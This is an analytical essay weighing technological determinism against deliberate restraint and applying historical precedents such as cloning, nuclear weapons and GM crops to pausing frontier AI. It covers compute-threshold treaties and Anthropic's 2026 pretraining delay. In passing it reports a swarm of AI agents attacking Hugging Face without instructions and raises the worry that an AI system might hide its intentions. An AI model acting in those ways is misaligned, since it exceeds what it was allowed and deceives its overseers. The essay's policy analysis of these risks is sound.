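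They begin with how often people invent the same thing independently. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Alexander Graham Bell's and Elisha Gray's lawyers filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Societies with no contact also develop similar technologies and institutions. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they found a civilisation that had irrigation, currency, the concept of zero and a standing army, despite over 10,000 years of separate development. Inventions also seem to follow quickly once their prerequisites exist. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

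The most damaging argument Barnett and colleagues make against Maas is about substitutes. Governments can restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do much the same job at a similar price. They say the true test is a technology that does something nothing else can, such as the nuclear bomb, which many countries built despite efforts to stop them. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years. Barnett and colleagues accept that people can delay or regulate a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages, but not that they can go without it.

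A determinist can therefore accept everything Maas says about undercounting, because even many more examples of projects that gave way to something better, as Project West Ford did, would not be evidence against determinism.

However, the evidence from simultaneous invention is weaker than it looks, because all of it comes from things that somebody did invent. Technologies that nobody pursued have no rival inventors to compare, so the determinists have a selection problem much like the one Maas describes. Nuclear weapons are also a mixed example, since nobody prevented the first bomb but most of the states that considered getting one never did. Barnett and colleagues could reply that an alliance with the United States was a good substitute for a bomb, which is plausible for West Germany and Japan, but their theory rules out less with each substitute they accept.

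In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, whose own company builds AI meant to keep people economically useful, makes a general form of this objection. He says the theory is unfalsifiable because its defenders can always decide afterwards that a technology nobody developed was not decisively important. His main historical example is the wheel. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys, and the Maya built a causeway more than sixty miles long, but neither used carts. A shortage of draught animals doesn't explain why they had no wheelbarrows. This is good evidence against a fixed order of invention, but not for restraint, since there is no sign that anyone thought carts too dangerous.

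Drago also points to renewable energy, which governments subsidised long before it could compete with fossil fuels. The example fits the determinists' theory better than he allows. If people can restrain only technologies that have substitutes, building a good substitute is a way to make restraint possible.

In another reply to Mechanize, Kulveit objects that humanity may become better at acting together, in which case its past failures to steer technology would be a poor guide. This objection is also a problem for Maas, because past successes would be a poor guide for the same reason.

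### Human cloning

Barnett and colleagues concede that human cloning looks like a genuine counterexample, but argue that a cloning programme would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that only about one generation has passed since human cloning became feasible.

Dave Karpf, an American media scholar, found that the technology magazine *WIRED* repeatedly presented human cloning as inevitable between 1997 and 2002. In 1998 it ran an essay by Richard Seed, a physicist who planned to clone a human and wrote, "If I don't do it, someone else will." A February 2001 cover story expected a human clone within twelve months. Karpf, writing in 2024, notes that none of these predictions came true.

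Karpf thinks the forecasters had a false picture of science, in which a lone genius breaks the rules and everyone else has to adapt. Cloning Dolly the sheep took 277 attempts. A team trying the same with humans would have needed a laboratory and money, and would have had to deceive its own university for years. President Clinton had also cut off federal funding. Karpf dismisses the rogue scientist a little too quickly, since a Chinese researcher did edit the genes of human embryos before the authorities arrested him. But Karpf is right that ordinary institutions can stop a great deal without a global police force.

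Human cloning is valuable to Maas because it answers the worry that less careful rivals will go ahead when others hold back. Many governments held back, largely for ethical reasons, and nobody else is known to have gone ahead. Technical difficulty explains some of this, though less since 2018, when Chinese scientists announced that they had cloned monkeys by much the same method as Dolly. The example is weaker because governments had little temptation to clone people. Karpf himself says that the arguments for doing so were never compelling, so governments gave up very little.

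### Evidence that would separate the two views

Both sides accept that projects get delayed and expect people to abandon unworkable or redundant ones, so more examples of either would not settle the dispute. A clear counterexample to determinism would be a technology that works, has no good substitute and promises large gains soon to a particular state or company. Everyone able to build it would also have to hold back for decades because of risk, law or reputation. Cloning does not promise such large gains, geoengineering has not been shown to work, and only some countries have held back from nuclear weapons.

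To answer Drago's objection, researchers would have to judge how tempting a technology was without knowing what became of it. They could take every new weapon that the American armed forces formally requested in one decade, and ask historians to rate its expected advantages and substitutes using only documents written before the decision on whether to build it. Determinists should expect the military to have built nearly all of the highest-rated weapons, while Maas should expect it not to have built a fair number of them, in some cases because of risk or law. The study would also supply a denominator, the total number of weapons considered, which Maas's list lacks.

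The timing of inventions could also be used to test determinism. Asterisk's *The universal tech tree* describes a project to put all major inventions on a timeline and map the connections between them. Researchers could use it to measure how long people took to invent something once they had the prerequisites. Short gaps would support determinism, and gaps of centuries, as with the flying shuttle, would be evidence against it. But the timeline leaves out whatever nobody invented, so it could not measure restraint directly.

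Cases where a substitute gets worse would also be useful evidence. Germany lost much of its Russian gas in 2022, postponed its nuclear exit by a few months, and closed its last reactors in April 2023 anyway. This is only mild evidence that political opposition was strong, because Germany could still burn coal. The United States may provide a harder test. Guerra and Khlaaf report that AI companies hope to get another five to fifty gigawatts of power from nuclear energy by 2028. If these companies, which are rich and want power quickly, get reactors built where utilities could not, the determinists will have a good example.

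Anyone who predicts that a technology will arrive eventually would still need to say how long they are prepared to wait. Most of the global pauses that Heninger has found lasted about 50 years. Without a date, no one can test the prediction, because its proponents can wait out a pause of any length.

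## What the precedents imply for AI

Some technologies are much easier to give up than others, so the historical record is relevant to AI only as far as AI resembles the technologies in it. In his Verfassungsblog essay of August 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Maas judged that three features that had helped states and companies give up technologies on their own were weak or absent in AI: a long development period without profitable products, a single owner, and public aversion.

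### Stopping alone

An AI company can sell each model while it works on the next, whereas a half-finished superbomb earns nothing, so the lack of profitable intermediate products no longer holds developers back. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had been profitable for two quarters in a row by September 2026, as Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), and was preparing to go public on the promise of a $30 trillion market.

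No single institution owns the technology, either. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Control is more concentrated in the supply chain, where a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, using machines and memory from a handful of suppliers.

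Governments can also act quickly against companies on their own territory. According to the newsletter article *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026), the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026 and then restricted OpenAI's. Delaying sales for about three weeks is a much weaker restraint than stopping development.

Public aversion is the most promising of the three. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, half of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, and only a tenth said the reverse. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI down. But many people who worry about AI also use it, which was never true of radiological weapons. In *The Closing Window*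 (2026), Peter Barnett expects restraint to become harder as the economy, armed forces and private life come to depend on AI.

Charlie Harrison, a researcher who has taken part in AI protests, tried to estimate how much protest and public advocacy contributed to earlier decisions. Each estimate is the probability of the decision with protest minus the probability without it, in percentage points.

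| Decision | Contribution of protest |
|---|---|
| Tighter British climate targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard geoengineering experiment | 30–60 |
| European halt to approving genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| President Reagan's turn towards arms control, 1980s | 20–40 |
| German exit from nuclear power | 10–30 |
| National bans on ozone-destroying CFCs, late 1970s | 5–25 |
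| Arms treaties that followed Reagan's turn | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan's surrender of its nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden's abandonment of its nuclear programme | 1–15 |
| Tighter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

These are informed guesses. Harrison spent a few hours on each case, and changed the definition after a reader pointed out that the first version assumed protest had made each decision certain. Still, the pattern is believable. Protest seems to have had the most effect where one government or university could decide alone, and the least where several states had to agree.

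Genetically modified crops are the closest match to AI, because powerful companies expected large profits from them and no disaster had turned the public against them. European opponents won within a few years, against an industry that spent more than $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003. But American farmers now plant over 70 million hectares of these crops a year, compared with about 0.1 million in Europe. The main worry with AI is that restraint in one region would likewise fail to stop others.

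### Agreeing to stop

Maas's essay does not list the features of past weapons bans that AI lacks. He had been more hopeful in a 2019 article in *Contemporary Security Policy*, which drew three lessons for military AI from the control of nuclear weapons. Norms can slow a weapon's spread once institutions have adopted them. Organised groups of experts can get arms control started. Complex military systems will have accidents whatever their operators do, so a promise of human control offers little assurance.

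The lesson about accidents is a reason to want restraint, but it doesn't make restraint more likely. The lesson about experts has better support. Harrison credits a network of American and Soviet specialists with persuading two US senators to create the programme that helped Kazakhstan disarm, and the employees behind *Pacing the Frontier* could play a similar part. The comparison is weakest on money, because most states had no commercial use for a nuclear bomb, whereas a treaty on AI would require companies to give up their main source of growth.

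Competition may be less of an obstacle to restraint than it looks. In a 2026 essay on restraining AI, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, disputes the common description of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task), 60% if your rival builds it first, and 10% if neither rushes.

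Here, extinction counts as 0, a world led by your country as 1, a world led by the rival as *v*, which is less than 1, and a world in which neither rushed as *w*. If the rival rushes, your country does better by rushing too, because rushing is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.4*v*. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9*w*, so your country does better by holding back whenever *w* is above about 0.56. If the rival reasons the same way, each side does best by doing what the other does, and both can settle on restraint without anyone forcing them to.

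This depends on both sides believing in the danger. As Carlsmith says, a government that doesn't believe in it will rush regardless and won't want an agreement. Persuading governments of the risk is therefore at least as important as designing a treaty.

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, have drafted an international agreement on AI. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training any model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence.

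The limit is strict, at about a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. People could keep using existing models, so they would give up less under the ban. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this does not yet exist.

Peter Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent for the inspections. Under them, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other monitor nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But inspectors can count missiles without learning how to build them. Carlsmith observes that an international body deciding whether a new model was safe would probably need to know how its developer made it, and the developer's government would expect those secrets to reach its rivals. An agreement that only prohibits avoids this problem, but it includes no way to approve anything later.

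### Invention and copying

Jeffrey Heninger, whose case studies for AI Impacts supplied several examples of restraint, argues that regulators can prevent an invention much more easily than they can prevent its spread. Advanced research needs skilled people, capital, the rule of law and the prospect of profit, and countries that flout international rules seldom attract such research. Copying is easier because copiers already know the invention works and can follow an existing design. By Heninger's count, about ten countries have nuclear weapons, but only the United States and France developed them independently. The French case is debatable because some of France's scientists had worked on the Allied wartime project, but the general pattern is plausible.

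In AI, training a model roughly corresponds to inventing a technology, and running the model corresponds to copying it. Peter Barnett writes that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but can then run on a few. The weights of the largest open models (the numbers that training produces) take up about a terabyte and fit on a cheap hard drive. Nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. South Africa could dismantle its bombs and let inspectors account for the uranium, but a government that had trained a dangerous model could not offer similar proof. So the precedents in which a state gave up a weapon it already had are a poor guide to AI, and restraint would have to come before training.

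Even a ban on training weakens with time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computation needed halves about every eight months. If the leader stops and a rival with a share *s* of its computing power carries on, the rival catches up after 8 × log₂(1/*s*) months. A rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half years.

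The answer depends heavily on the rate of progress. Peter Barnett reports estimates from threefold to sixtyfold improvement a year. At sixtyfold, the rival with a tenth of the computing power would need only about seven months. A pause would probably slow this research, while AI that could do it would speed it up. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of maintaining restraint for a few years, but doubts that it could do so for decades.

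Maas wanted restraint as a backup, and Peter Barnett explains how that option could be lost. Governments could still remove some obstacles, such as the political influence of AI companies or a refusal to admit inspectors. Advances in algorithms and the training of a dangerous model are almost impossible to reverse, and nobody will know beforehand which advance or model will put restraint out of reach. Barnett therefore recommends cheap preparations now that don't commit anyone to stopping AI development. Governments could require chips to report their location, steer small customers towards renting computing power instead of buying chips, and keep the number of chipmakers small.

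### Maas's levers

Maas encourages lawyers to look beyond norms and treaties to other factors that have held technologies back. His examples suggest four ways to restrain a technology, though he identified them from events that nobody had planned.

Uncertainty about the law is one source of restraint. On Maas's account, the English neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Opposition from hand sawyers probably mattered too, since a crowd of them wrecked a new mill at Limehouse, in east London, in 1768. Companies with large legal departments would not make a mistake like that for long, and real uncertainty has not stopped AI companies, which trained models on copyrighted books before courts had settled whether they could. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, and continued training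 models.

Policymakers' perceptions look more promising. Reagan at first suggested that the Soviets had manipulated the campaigners for a nuclear freeze, and later told them "I'm with you". Heninger notes that officials can't be sure AI will deliver the wealth its promoters promise, because promoters of every technology talk this way. That doubt is harder to sustain now that AI companies make money, but perceptions of the risk have shifted in favor of restraint. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without instructions. His change of mind carries some weight because his company has a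 lot to lose from a slowdown.

Rivalry between institutions delayed India's bomb and the Soviet Union's first intercontinental missiles. It is hard to see how it would delay AI. A quarrel can stall a programme that has one owner, but if a quarrel stalled one AI company, its competitors would take the lead. The clearest conflict of interest at present works against restraint, because Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use. Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, whereas Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, had come out against slowing two days earlier.

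The remaining lever is investment in hardware. The computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for what happened to neural networks, the technique behind today's AI. For decades most computers worked through instructions one after another, which suited programs made of hand-written rules. Neural networks need to do vast numbers of multiplications at once, and they took off only when researchers adopted graphics chips, which companies had developed for video games. Hooker notes that in 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores for a network that learned to recognise cats, and that a year later another team did the same job with two cores and four graphics chips.

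Maas suggests that lawyers could help reroute investment in hardware to bring about such a lock-in deliberately. The money now invested in chips for neural networks makes that very difficult, but the effect could be large if it were done. The best argument for a large effect comes from *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* by wolajacy (2026), an opponent of pausing who thinks rapid progress depends on the momentum of investment. In wolajacy's view, if that momentum were broken, only the slow improvement of chips would be left.

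### Anthropic's delay

In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company first wanted to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. No incident had prompted the decision, and Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it is slightly too low. Anthropic loses much less than six weeks of progress because its researchers keep working during the delay.

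Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own AI research. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effects of 14-day and 60-day waits. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months and a 14-day wait by only 37 days, because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might buy "an extra year or two".

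All of this is delay, not restraint in Maas's sense, because Anthropic has set a month to start its next model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The decision also doesn't seem to have required much sacrifice. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the morning of the announcement, so investors evidently didn't expect it to cost the company much.

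In the same essay, Amodei says he believes AI can be built safely, and that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". This is nearly the condition Maas gives for giving up the technology, but Anthropic would be stopping alone, with competitors a few months behind.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is closer to what Maas means, because it has no end date and could last for decades. But its purpose is still to postpone superintelligence until someone can build it safely.

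### Whether a pause would ever end

Matthew Barnett, one of the three determinists from Mechanize (not the Barnett of *The Closing Window*), objected in 2023 that a pause meant to be temporary could become permanent. He divided past moratoria into those that soon ended and those that became law. Scientists halted some experiments on recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them after agreeing on safety rules the next year. The halt to atmospheric nuclear tests that began in 1958 led to the treaty of 1963, and bans on human cloning show no sign of ending. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that turned into a complete exit.

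Barnett thought AI might well follow the same course, and gave a 10% to 50% chance that open-ended restrictions would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. If the fear is that an AI system might hide its intentions, nobody may ever be able to prove that one is safe. Computing power would also accumulate during the pause, so lifting the pause could cause a sudden jump in capabilities, which would give governments another reason to wait. wolajacy adds that investors would leave and might not come back.

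This is a serious drawback for anyone who thinks aligned AI would be enormously valuable, and some proposals are open to the objection. In 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe. Scientists may not reach such a consensus for a very long time, whatever the evidence.

Carlsmith suggests a better rule: compare the benefit of each further year of a pause with its harm. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both risks, another year of waiting is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight one gives to people alive now. Early years of research could easily achieve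 that, but later ones might not, and the pause should then end even though some risk remains.

The precedents are also less discouraging than Barnett suggests. Few people stood to make money from human cloning, so hardly anyone lobbied to legalise it, whereas AI companies would lobby hard to end a pause. Improvements in algorithms also make a long ban difficult to enforce, so a permanent one is unlikely. Investors abandoned AI in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and returned both times.

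Germany's nuclear exit remains a fair warning, because the power companies wanted to keep their reactors and still had to close them. A treaty could reduce the danger by expiring every few years unless its members voted to renew it. But the pause would then also lapse if a major power lost interest, whether or not anyone had learned to build the technology safely.
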